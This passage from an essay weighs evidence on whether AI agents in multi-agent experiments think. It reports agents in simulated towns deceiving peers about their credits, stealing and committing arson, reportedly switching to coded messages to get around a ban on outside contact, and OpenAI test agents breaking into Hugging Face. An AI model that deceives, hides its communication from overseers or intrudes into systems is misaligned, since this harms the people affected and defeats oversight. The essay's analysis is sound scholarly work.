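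Deception is the best-checked mental term in the study. A language model flagged 81 actions as deceptive, and the researchers compared each with the town's ledger and logs. They confirmed 39, rejected 14, could not check 17, and set aside 11 that belonged to declared experiments among the Claude agents. Some of the rejected flags were for truthful reports of a theft. In the typical confirmed case, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while the ledger showed that it had some.

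The prompt showed each of these agents its balance on every turn, so they had the information they needed to make honest claims. This supports the word "deception" better than a false statement alone would. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed cases of deception. The counts exaggerate the number of separate lies, because a false plea to five neighbours counted five times. The 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes.

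### The town with four developers' models

The mixed town matters most here because its agents came from separately trained models. Three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's count. The paper compares each model's offence rate in the mixed town, measured as a share of all its actions, with its rate in its own town.

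| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call the changes "normative drift", meaning that an agent takes on the norms of the agents around it. The company's post goes further and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Its evidence is the behavior of Kade, a Claude agent. By the tenth day, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from her twice.

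Those were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions. In the Claude town, the agent with the same name and role committed none in 1,826. At Kade's rate in the mixed town, that agent would have committed about 1.3 offences on average, and would have committed none about one time in four by chance. The other nine Claude agents in that town committed none either, which makes chance less likely. But all three of Kade's offences arose in one dispute with one opponent, and an agent that had adopted a norm of theft would presumably have stolen from others too. Retaliation fits the record better, and a simple rule of answering repeated harm with harm would produce it.

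The paper attributes the much larger drop in Grok's rate to the influence of a "low-violation majority", although elsewhere it says that the Claude agents in the same town lived among a "high-violation majority". The towns also differed in which characters Grok ran. In the all-Grok town, the violence began when the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator, who hit back, and the resource strategist joined in with a theft. In the mixed town, Grok ran only the intelligence specialist, and Gemini ran the other two. Grok's rate may have fallen because it no longer had the most quarrelsome roles, or because its agents had fewer partners who would hit back. The researchers would have to match agents by role as well as by model to separate these causes from a change of norms.

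The study shows that role alone did not determine behaviour. Kade's role was to take risks, and its offence rate was 0.07 per cent when Claude played it in the mixed town and 3.6 per cent when Grok played it in the Grok town.

Other events in the mixed town can be described in at least two ways. The survivors passed a proposal to create a new agent called Lux, prepared a welcome for it and published a letter to it, but Lux was never created. The paper treats this as serious deliberation about replacing the dead in its discussion of population, but counts Lux as a fabricated agent in its list of misinformation.

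The two Claude agents also wrote papers. One by the agent Lovely cited four earlier papers from the town, including one by Kade, and the researchers describe this as a "self-organized" research programme. Lovely also laid 47 bricks for a monument to agents that had died. Nobody designed the monument or chose the subjects of the papers, but the agents had instructions to do this kind of activity. Lovely's role was to preserve the town's history and create shared rituals, and every prompt described scientific exploration as the town's "richest calling".

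The company reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal, which it calls voluntary self-termination, and that she described the vote in a diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The Claude and Gemini towns kept all their agents in the reported run, so the vote most likely took place in the mixed town. The record consists of the vote and the diary entry, which are consistent with an agent that represented its own removal and preferred it, but also with a model that continued a story of social breakdown to a fitting end.

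### Emergence World 2

On 15 September 2026, the company released results from a second study. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven worlds. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* counts eight because it lists the mixed-model world alongside seven single-model ones. Each world had ten agents and ran for 16 days. The models were newer and mostly more capable than those in the first study: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. Barkley describes a single trial and mentions no repeats.

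The Grok world again died out on the fourth day. Most of the attention went to language. The share of messages that the researchers could not follow reached almost 55 per cent in the Gemini world, 50 per cent in the GPT world and more than 40 per cent in the Claude world. It reached 20 per cent with DeepSeek and almost always stayed below 5 per cent with Qwen and Mistral. La Nación's headline says that the agents invented a language to keep humans out, but these figures do not establish that motive.

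Messages can become hard to follow because agents are hiding something, because they have shortened their shared terms, or because the text has stopped meaning much. In the GPT world, "clean null" came to mean the verified absence of a signal, and the agents used it 863 times. The researchers could not work out what some other new phrases meant, such as "mouthless action-change". The first study found that the Gemini agents built elaborate shared stories with no basis in the state of their town, so some of the unreadable messages may have had little meaning rather than a hidden one. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether the agents that received such a message acted on it consistently.

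Repetition alone is weak evidence of a new language. The phrase "ledger remembers who", a warning that actions leave a trace, appeared almost 5,000 times, or about 31 times per agent per day. According to 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, it appeared in the Mistral world, which was among the easiest to follow. Each use put the phrase into other agents' contexts, and ten copies of one model were likely to repeat it in similar ways.

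The mixed world offers a better test. Its agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check that settles a dispute. A count by model would show whether models from several developers adopted this usage. If they did, they formed a convention during the run, which their parameters alone would not explain.

The researchers also introduced planned disturbances, which do not appear in accounts of the first study. In one, fraudulent messages misled a group of ten agents, which then leaked information, transferred money and drew in others, according to 24tv.ua. In another, Barkley reports, agents accepted false claims from other agents without checking them and voted to "kill" one of their group. The failure to check is observed behaviour, but it is unknown whether the agents represented the "killing" as anything more than removing a program from a simulation.

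The strongest claim of concealment concerns the Claude agents. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* reports that after a ban on communicating with outsiders, they stopped using the word "contact" and continued in coded messages. If that account is accurate, it is better evidence of concealment than the unreadable messages, because the agents' wording changed when the ban was imposed. The evidence would be stronger still if the word returned after researchers lifted the ban.

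HuffPost Greece's *Πείραμα με AI agents* also reports that an agent called Mira chose to delete itself in the second study. The company had already reported such an event in May, so the article may have combined the two studies.

### Agents outside planned experiments

In the AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in 2025, agents from several developers pursue open-ended goals set by the organisers, such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, and all of them share a group chat. They deal with real websites and real people, so the setting is more natural than a simulated town. But the village has no parallel copy in which one agent is missing or all the agents run the same model, so an observer can record that one agent took up another's plan but can't tell what the first agent would have done alone.

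Studying more agents does not solve this problem. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents that run continuously among people and other agents, reports that Moltbook, a discussion site restricted to AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. That figure does not show how many different models the accounts used, or how much of their behaviour came from their owners' instructions.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part after organising through a shared message board.

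### The cases compared

| Case | Relation between the agents | Mental terms used | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conflict experiment | Copies of one model | Assuming hostility, considering others' goals | 120 episodes per model; no mixed groups |
| Anthropic's tournaments | Copies of one model | Strategising, conceding | None; several episodes picked out |
| Anthropic's search for security flaws | Copies of one model | Learning to specialise | Comparison with agents working separately |
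| Google DeepMind's mathematics agents | One developer's agents | Conversion, whistleblowing | None; the cheating was unplanned |
| Emergence World, single-model towns | Copies of one model | Deception | Same roles and rules for four models; claims checked against a ledger; one run reported per town |
| Emergence World, mixed town | Models from different developers | Learning norms, choosing to die | Comparison with single-model towns, but not matched by role |
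| Emergence World 2 | Copies in seven worlds, different developers' models in one | Inventing a language, hiding intentions | Same setting for each model; planned disturbances |
| AI Village | Models from different developers | Collaboration | None |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | One developer's agents | Collaboration | None; an incident, not an experiment |

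## The case that the behaviour only resembles thought

Many of the agents described so far did things that, in a person, would come from suspicion, remorse or loyalty. On the deflationary view, the agents produced the behaviour without the mental state. In its strongest form, the view is that each agent has a real and sometimes remarkable ability, but not the one its behaviour suggests.

### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

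The view comes from animal psychology. C. Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, had a terrier called Tony that could open a garden gate. Morgan had watched Tony's many failed attempts, and trial and error was enough to explain the success. Someone who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood how the gate worked. Morgan's rule, now called Morgan's canon, is that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one can fairly explain what it did. He later added that complex interpretations are acceptable if there is independent evidence that the species is highly intelligent.

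The standard example of the canon at work is Clever Hans, a horse that answered sums and questions about dates and music by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions, and reports in *Clever Hans* (1907) that the horse got 90 to 100 per cent of answers right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10 per cent when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89 per cent of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in two of the 35 in which he could not.

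The horse was responding to movements of the questioner's head. Questioners bent slightly forward after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads very slightly upward at the right number, which stopped it. They did not know they were doing this, and most onlookers could not see it. Pfungst could get any number of taps he wanted by making the movements deliberately.

Looser controls had led to the wrong conclusion. In one series of 108 tests with smaller blinders, observers could not tell in 39 of them whether the horse, Hans, had seen the questioner, and he got 72 per cent of those 39 right. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, counted these as tests in which Hans had not seen the questioner, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual signs.

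Hans was better than people at reading small movements, but he could not count. A language-model agent's equivalent of the head movement is anything in its context or training that leads it to the right response without the supposed ability. *ToMBench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, uses the term "Clever Hans" for models that may succeed through accidental correlations.

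Morgan's canon does not apply straightforwardly to trained models. Morgan ranked mental processes by their place in evolution, but a trained model has no such place. A "lower" process is also not always simpler. Storing a separate response for each of 10¹⁷ kitchens, for example, would be far more complicated than having one rule about the other cook. A deflationist therefore has to name a specific lower process and test it, as Pfungst did.

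### Continuing the scene

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose that a language model in effect plays a character. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far, and software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If the text begins by describing a helpful assistant, the likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. The character changes as the conversation adds to its description. The training text includes novels, screenplays and interviews, which provide many characters to play. A conversation that sets up a love triangle can therefore lead the model to play a rejected lover, and one that threatens an AI can lead it to play the science-fiction AI that fights back.

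Their clearest illustration is the game of 20 questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a model that has only the conversation to work from picks nothing and just makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which would not happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

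The account also covers the apologies in Anthropic's conflict experiment, where copies of one model sabotaged one another and then left contrite notes in the shared files. By then, an agent's context contained its instructions, its own commands shutting down another program, and evidence that the program belonged to a colleague with a job to do. When people write about making such a discovery at work, what follows is often an apology, an explanation and a request for a manager to step in. The software then added the apology to the other agents' contexts, where a gracious reply was the likely continuation. On this account, no agent needed to regret anything, because the regret belongs to the character and came from the way people write about such situations.

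This argument has two limits. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have learned only to predict text, and said it was unclear how further training would affect their account. Developers now train agents extensively on whether they complete tasks, so the training may no longer reward predicting what a character would do. The 20-questions result also depends on the model having nowhere to write. Shanahan and colleagues note that an agent with a hidden notepad could record an object and keep to it. Many current agents keep notes, and the residents of Emergence World kept diaries.

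### A town designed to be believable

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the forerunner of today's simulated towns. Smallville had 25 agents, all running on the model behind ChatGPT, and each started with a paragraph describing its occupation and relationships. Software recorded each agent's experiences in plain language and retrieved the entries that were recent, important and relevant. The model used these entries to draw broader conclusions and write plans for the day, and the software added both to the record.

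The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two days, the agents passed on invitations, asked one another on dates to the party, and arrived together at the right time. Nobody had scripted the dates, but the role-play account explains them easily. An agent's context contained a Valentine's party and an acquaintance, and in many stories with those elements, one character asks the other out. The record then stored the invitation for both agents, so both later planned to be in the same place.

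Park and colleagues said their aim was believable behaviour, and they did not claim that the agents were attracted to each other. They compared the agents to animated Disney characters and warned in a footnote that their descriptions of the agents' actions "do not imply genuine agency". To evaluate the design, they interviewed the agents and compared the full version with versions that lacked memory, reflection or planning. The full version was the most believable.

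A team that keeps whichever features score highest on believability will end up with agents that seem to remember, care and intend. Some of those features will give the agent something useful, such as a record of an invitation, while others, such as a warmer tone, may only improve the appearance. A believability score cannot distinguish between these two kinds of feature. The same pressure exists wherever developers adjust a commercial model to seem friendly and polite.

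The coordination behind the party was real, since an agent with no record of the invitation would have had no reason to turn up. The agents stored information about a shared plan and acted on it two days later. But the researchers had built the memory and the planning, so only the social events were emergent.

### The dispute over false-belief tests

A more direct test for representations of other minds comes from child psychology. In a false-belief task, a character believes something the child knows to be untrue. For example, someone finds an opaque bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside.

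According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Kosinski compared 11 language models with past results from children on this task and on a similar one in which somebody moves an object while the character is away. He concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in the models, or the tests do not measure it in people. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks to rule out memorised answers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. The *Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026) describes an early result in which the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 93 per cent and was placed at the level of a nine-year-old. Since the stronger model received the lower "mental age", that age probably depended heavily on how the researchers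 wrote and scored the tasks.

Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of his alterations the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and the correct answer changes. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but often still answered the altered one as though the label had misled the character. The alteration works like Pfungst's blinders because it keeps the familiar story and label and changes only what the character can see, the one thing a model tracking beliefs would have to take into account.

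That exchange is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 later matched people on a larger set of false-belief tasks and beat them on tests of irony. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later, harder test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both released in 2024, scored slightly above chance. It also reports a benchmark in which models play characters and state their thoughts before each line. Even strong models did worse than people on it, particularly on false beliefs. A current model's answer to the popcorn story is weak evidence, because the story and its alterations have been public for years and may be in the training data.

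### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a perfect score on such tests would not show that a model responds well to the partner it actually has. The tests measure "literal" theory of mind, which is how accurately a model predicts others. An agent that has to deal with others also needs to respond well to them, which the paper calls "functional" theory of mind. In people, accurate prediction usually leads to good responses, so psychologists rarely measure the two separately.

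Literal theory of mind can be scored as the percentage of a partner's moves that the model predicts correctly. The functional measure is regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best response to its partner:

Δ = Σ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the agent earned in round t, and rₜ* is what the best response to that partner would have earned.

The researchers had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, always playing paper scores 1 per round. An agent that plays the three moves equally often scores 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round. For comparison, the researchers also ran a simple program that keeps a table of past moves and scores.

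| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-keeping program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played little better than at random. The deflationary view explains this well. The model first learned to predict text, and a long column of "rock" is easy to continue. It can do that without using its prediction to choose its own move.

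Part of the gap may reflect weak reasoning in general, not a specific failure to consider the partner. Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to play, but the model's regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximising the reward. Regret fell to 0.103 when the researchers also removed the table of payoffs from the prompt. Since removing relevant information helped, the model was probably handling the long prompt poorly.

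Models trained to reason step by step do better, but unevenly. Against partners with a fixed move, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.074, slightly better than the table-keeping program, although it predicted only 63.7 per cent of their moves. Against tit-for-tat partners, which copy the other player's last move, its regret rose to 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the program, even though a player can beat such a partner every time by choosing whatever beats its own last move. With tit-for-tat partners, the same model did far better than the program in a coordination game but far worse in the prisoner's dilemma.

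These models are all old now, and each was weaker than the best models available at the time. But newer models have shown a similar mismatch. In the Cat & Dog game, for example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no reason to prefer either code and then used one anyway.

These results weaken the use of an agent's stated predictions as evidence of thought. If a pricing agent writes "my rival will retaliate if I undercut" and keeps its price high, the prediction may not have influenced the decision. Nor do the results show that adaptation proves thought. The table-keeping program adapted well to every kind of partner, and nobody would say that it thinks about them. Riemer and colleagues accept this. They use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, and neither kind they distinguish requires an explicit model of the partner.

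### Buckner's objection

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner recommends Morgan's canon to guard against crediting machines with too much, but he also warns against "anthropofabulation", the opposite mistake of judging other minds by a human standard while exaggerating how well people meet it. Comparative psychologists made this mistake when they tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and treated the results as comparable. He also criticises sceptics who redefine "real" learning each time an animal or machine meets the old definition.

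Much of the deflationary case also applies to people. They apologise out of habit and ask each other out because it is Valentine's Day. They often give sincere explanations of their actions that do not match the causes. They also miss trivial alterations to familiar stories. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. A model's failure on an altered story therefore counts against it only to the extent that people do better on the same story.

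Buckner's article set language aside, though he thought the same biases affect how people judge it. He also did not claim to show that neural networks think like people. His objection has little force against the rock, paper, scissors result, because the models there were compared with a table of past moves, which did better than they did, rather than with an idealised human.

### Whether role-play needs a model of others

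One of the role-play account's own examples raises a difficulty for it. A model plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. That requires keeping track of what each buyer knows, which is close to what psychologists mean by theory of mind.

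A deflationist can answer that each buyer has said what they don't know, so the information is already in the text and the model only has to continue a familiar kind of scene. That may be true of two buyers and one car, but it becomes less plausible with more characters, or when the model has to infer what someone knows from what they could have seen.

Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is an agent with its own goals behind the character, but they take no position on what the model represents internally, which could include other people. A novelist doesn't want to commit the murder in her book, but she has to know which characters have seen the body. Similarly, the regret in the agents' apologies could be pure role-play even if the model that wrote them was accurately tracking what the other agents wanted. Evidence that an agent has no stable self, such as the 20-questions game, therefore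 does not show that it has no working model of its partners.

### What evidence would move a deflationist

The most useful evidence would come from cases where an agent that tracks other agents would behave differently from one that continues a familiar scene. Researchers could alter the apology case as Ullman altered the bag task, by rerunning the conflict with logs showing that a scheduled clean-up job, not the agent, had deleted the colleague's files. An agent that tracks who did what would explain the cause, while one that is continuing a familiar scene would probably still apologise.

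Researchers could run a similar test on the Emergence World agents that falsely claimed to have no credits. If an agent made the claim only to neighbours who could not see its balance, its lie would depend on what the listener knew. The result would be stronger if the agent had to infer what its neighbours could see and the setting did not resemble a familiar story.

In games, a deflationist should want an agent's predictions about its partner to change together with its actions. If researchers change the partner's habits midway, the agent should revise its prediction first and then its play, including against partners whose rules it is unlikely to have met in training. It should also do better than a table of past moves, since otherwise the table is the simpler explanation. The most direct evidence would be a state inside the model that represents the partner's knowledge or goal and that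 changes the agent's choices in the expected way when researchers alter it.

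## Whether inner organisation or dependable behaviour makes cognition real

A deflationist who wants to see a state inside the model, as well as the right behaviour, assumes that inner organisation matters. Many philosophers agree, but others think that having a belief just means dependably behaving as a believer would. Two people on opposite sides could agree on every price that a selling agent will ever post and still disagree about whether it thinks.

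### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue that inner organisation matters to intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all rather than being cleverer than someone else. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That idea grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

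Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers writes out every conversation in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by deciding each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it always replies sensibly.

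The argument runs as follows:

1. A machine could in principle reply sensibly to anything by looking up replies that people wrote in advance.
2. Such a machine does not think, and any wit in its replies is the programmers' own.
3. If the capacity to reply sensibly were enough for thought, the machine would think.
4. That capacity is therefore not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

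Block calls the conclusion psychologism. He supports the second premise with a story about a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. The man uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly without any skill. An agent that relayed moves between two partners would look like a fine strategist to both.

Block considers the machine unintelligent because all it does is look things up, not because its conversations were copied. It would be just as unintelligent if they had come about by cosmic accident. A language model therefore isn't unintelligent merely because it learned from human text.

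*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. On this view, a good enough observer could detect the lack of intelligence without looking inside the machine. Block's set-up makes that hard, because any reply that revealed it would be a mistake by the programmers.

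### Whether its size matters

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of those make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine has to store (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block answers that the machine only has to be possible in principle. Equating intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly is a claim about what intelligence is, so a single possible exception refutes it, even if the machine would be too large to build. He also suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English and storing shared openings only once.

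In 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of the argument by proposing a further condition, that sensible replies count as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the work. Block replied that this concedes his point, since the condition concerns the inner process. He is right, and the concession means the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

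### What follows for trained networks

A network with a trillion parameters (10¹²) cannot store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. If it replies sensibly across a wide enough range, it must work out many of its replies, so it is not Block's machine. But that doesn't show that it thinks. Block also describes a smaller hybrid that combines some stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA could pick out "father" and ask what else came to mind about him. A trained network might contain far better tricks of this sort, and we could not tell from its size whether it did.

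Block's argument does not count against networks for being unlike brains, either. He imagines Martians who trade with people and write for human journals but process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He expects that anyone who builds an intelligent machine will give it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems.

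Another of Block's examples is closer to a language model playing a character. A computer holds a description of someone's psychology and calculates what that person would say. Block suspects that it would simulate the person's thoughts without thinking them, though he admits he has not fully argued for this. If he is right, a model could portray a suspicious seller accurately without suspecting anyone. It would still need to keep track of what the seller believes.

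Block rules out one kind of process but doesn't identify the kind that produces thought, saying only that his machine lacks a certain "richness". Chai and Railton give a more positive account. They argue that their seven capacities, from representation to autonomy, form a "functional kind" because together they enable a system to pursue a goal as circumstances change. A sponge larva, for example, uses information about its surroundings to swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A current could carry a grain of sand along a similar path without the sand using any such information. On this account, cognition comes in degrees in living and artificial systems alike, and an organised group might have some of its own.

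### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett discusses systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He calls this approach the intentional stance. An observer can instead take the physical stance and predict the system's behaviour from the laws of physics, or the design stance and predict it from what the system is built to do. *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, notes that he sometimes extends the intentional stance even to a thermostat.

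Predicting behaviour without tracing its physical causes can save a great deal of effort. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at them, but tracing light into the eye and signals through the nerves would be a hopeless way to make the same prediction.

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that this way of talking is more than a useful fiction. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits of information. If the dots form black and white bars, each ten dots wide, "ten black, ten white, and so on" is a much shorter description, even with a few exceptions added. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. As the picture gets noisier, the description needs more exceptions, until it is no shorter than the list.

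His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with three neighbours on comes on, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it can play chess. Someone who recognised a chess player could predict what came next by looking for a good move, while someone who saw only cells would have to calculate the states of trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps.

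Applied to minds, this means that a belief is real if attributing it predicts behaviour that no equally simple description predicts. The predictions have to succeed, so Dennett doesn't count astrology's patterns as real, because people haven't got rich by betting on them. He also holds that beliefs have effects and aren't mere summaries. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take it to mean predicts this better than the colour of the lettering does.

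*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's earlier claim that a system really is a believer, "in the fullest sense of the word", if its behaviour can be predicted well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers offers a way to discuss what models believe without first settling the dispute. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Quasi-desires are defined in the same way. Dennett would define belief itself roughly like this, but Chalmers defines only quasi-belief this way and leaves open whether a system with quasi-beliefs also has beliefs.

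On this view, Dennett's side is right that behaviour is enough to justify attributing states that help explain what a system does. If a model quasi-believes that a solution would be helpful and quasi-desires to help, it will normally offer that solution. The view also accepts Block's point that real belief may require something more. People with ordinary beliefs have the matching quasi-beliefs too, so the prefix "quasi-" does not mean that a belief is fake.

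A quasi-belief still requires some consistency. Chalmers accepts that models lack quasi-beliefs in areas where their behaviour is too unstable, but thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere to have many. In the Cat & Dog game, GPT-5.2 appealed to a natural convention, but its choices did not support this, so the appeal would be a poor basis for attributing even a quasi-belief about which code was natural.

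Chalmers also argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the model or the hardware. This fits Anthropic's conflict experiment, in which three copies of one model had separate contexts, so each could quasi-believe something different about who had shut down its program.

Predicting a seller's next price does not require deciding whether these states are beliefs. That decision is harder to postpone when judging whether two sellers colluded, if the answer depends on what they intended.

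### The two sellers again

Suppose the two agents have both posted a price of 14 for a thousand rounds. "Both post 14" describes the whole record, and adding that each expects retaliation doesn't help us predict anything more. Dennett's criterion therefore gives no reason to attribute that expectation, or the matching quasi-belief, to them. A follower of Block would also want more evidence, so the two sides agree here.

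They could learn more by changing the market. Keeping the price at 14 pays only if later rounds carry enough weight. If the board might soon close, reducing this weight, γ, to 0.4, holding the price is worth about 3.33, less than the 3.99 from undercutting once. An agent that wants profit and expects retaliation should then undercut. It should also undercut in a round it knows is the last, because its rival can no longer respond. An agent that copies the lowest posted price would stay at 14 in both cases.

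If observers tried a hundred such changes and could predict nearly all the results by assuming that the agent expected retaliation, a follower of Dennett would say that the agent did expect it, while a follower of Block would ask how the agent produced those results.

That question is practical here because a lookup machine for this market would be small. If each seller chooses among five prices, from 10 to 14, and the program remembers both sellers' prices for three rounds, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible histories. A programmer could work out a good response to each and store the results. Even with a separate table for each of the hundred market conditions, the program would hold only about 1.6 million prices. It would appear to consider its rival's reaction every time, but it would only be reading an entry from a table.

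Such a table soon becomes unmanageably large. Remembering ten rounds instead of three would require 5²⁰ entries, or about 95 trillion, for a single market condition. Both sides therefore have reason to test agents in more situations than a table could cover. To a follower of Dennett, success shows that attributing a belief to the agent is a short way to predict much of its behaviour, while to a follower of Block it is evidence that the agent does something more general than looking up answers.

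### What would count as evidence

Philosophers have also disagreed about what evidence an interpreter may use. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs and meanings from observable behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter to know all the physical facts. Lewis's version is less far-fetched for an AI agent, because researchers can record its internal activity.

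With some language-model agents, part of the evidence is in plain English. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that the best candidate for a Smallville agent's belief is a sentence in its stored memories. A selling agent might have the note "my rival drops to 10 if I undercut". Researchers could change it to "my rival never reacts" and see whether the agent starts to undercut. They would need to check its choices because, in the rock, paper, scissors experiments, a model could predict its partner well and still fail to use the prediction.

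| Finding about a selling agent | If inner organisation is what matters | If dependable behaviour is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps matching its rival's price | Too little to attribute an expectation | Too little, because a simpler description predicts as much |
| Across many new situations, it acts as if it expects retaliation | Good evidence of a matching inner state, but not proof | The agent expects retaliation |
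| Changing an inner state that represents the rival's response changes its price as expected | Strong evidence that the agent expects retaliation | Useful evidence about how it will behave in untested situations |
| It reads every price from a stored table | The agent does not expect retaliation | It may still count as expecting retaliation within the range that the table covers |

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and stable dispositions to act, and find the evidence for the dispositions inconclusive. A researcher who wants to predict what an agent will do next has good reason to look for both, whichever makes cognition real. Suppose two agents pass the same hundred tests, but one calculates its prices and the other reads them from a table. If the market then allows a new price, the calculating agent may cope, but the table has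 no entry for it. By looking inside the second agent, even a follower of Dennett could predict that its behaviour would stop being dependable.

### Where the disagreement remains

Suppose the table covers every situation the agent could ever face. No behavioural test can then tell the two agents apart, but inspecting their programs can, and both sides would accept the result. A follower of Block would conclude that only the calculating agent expects retaliation. Dennett argues that it can be reasonable to ignore which process produced a pattern, even when the evidence about the process is good. His example is a second set of bars, made by repeatedly smoothing loose clusters of dots until they had sharp edges. "Bar code" is still a good description of both pictures. Dennett could exclude the giant table by insisting on his condition about exponential search, but he would then be judging the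 agent partly by its inner process.

Observers can also disagree about a single agent. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well but make mistakes on different occasions, and neither can find a pattern in the mistakes that would improve the interpretation. Two observers of a selling agent could be in the same position if one thought it expected retaliation and the other thought it was simply cautious about changing its price.

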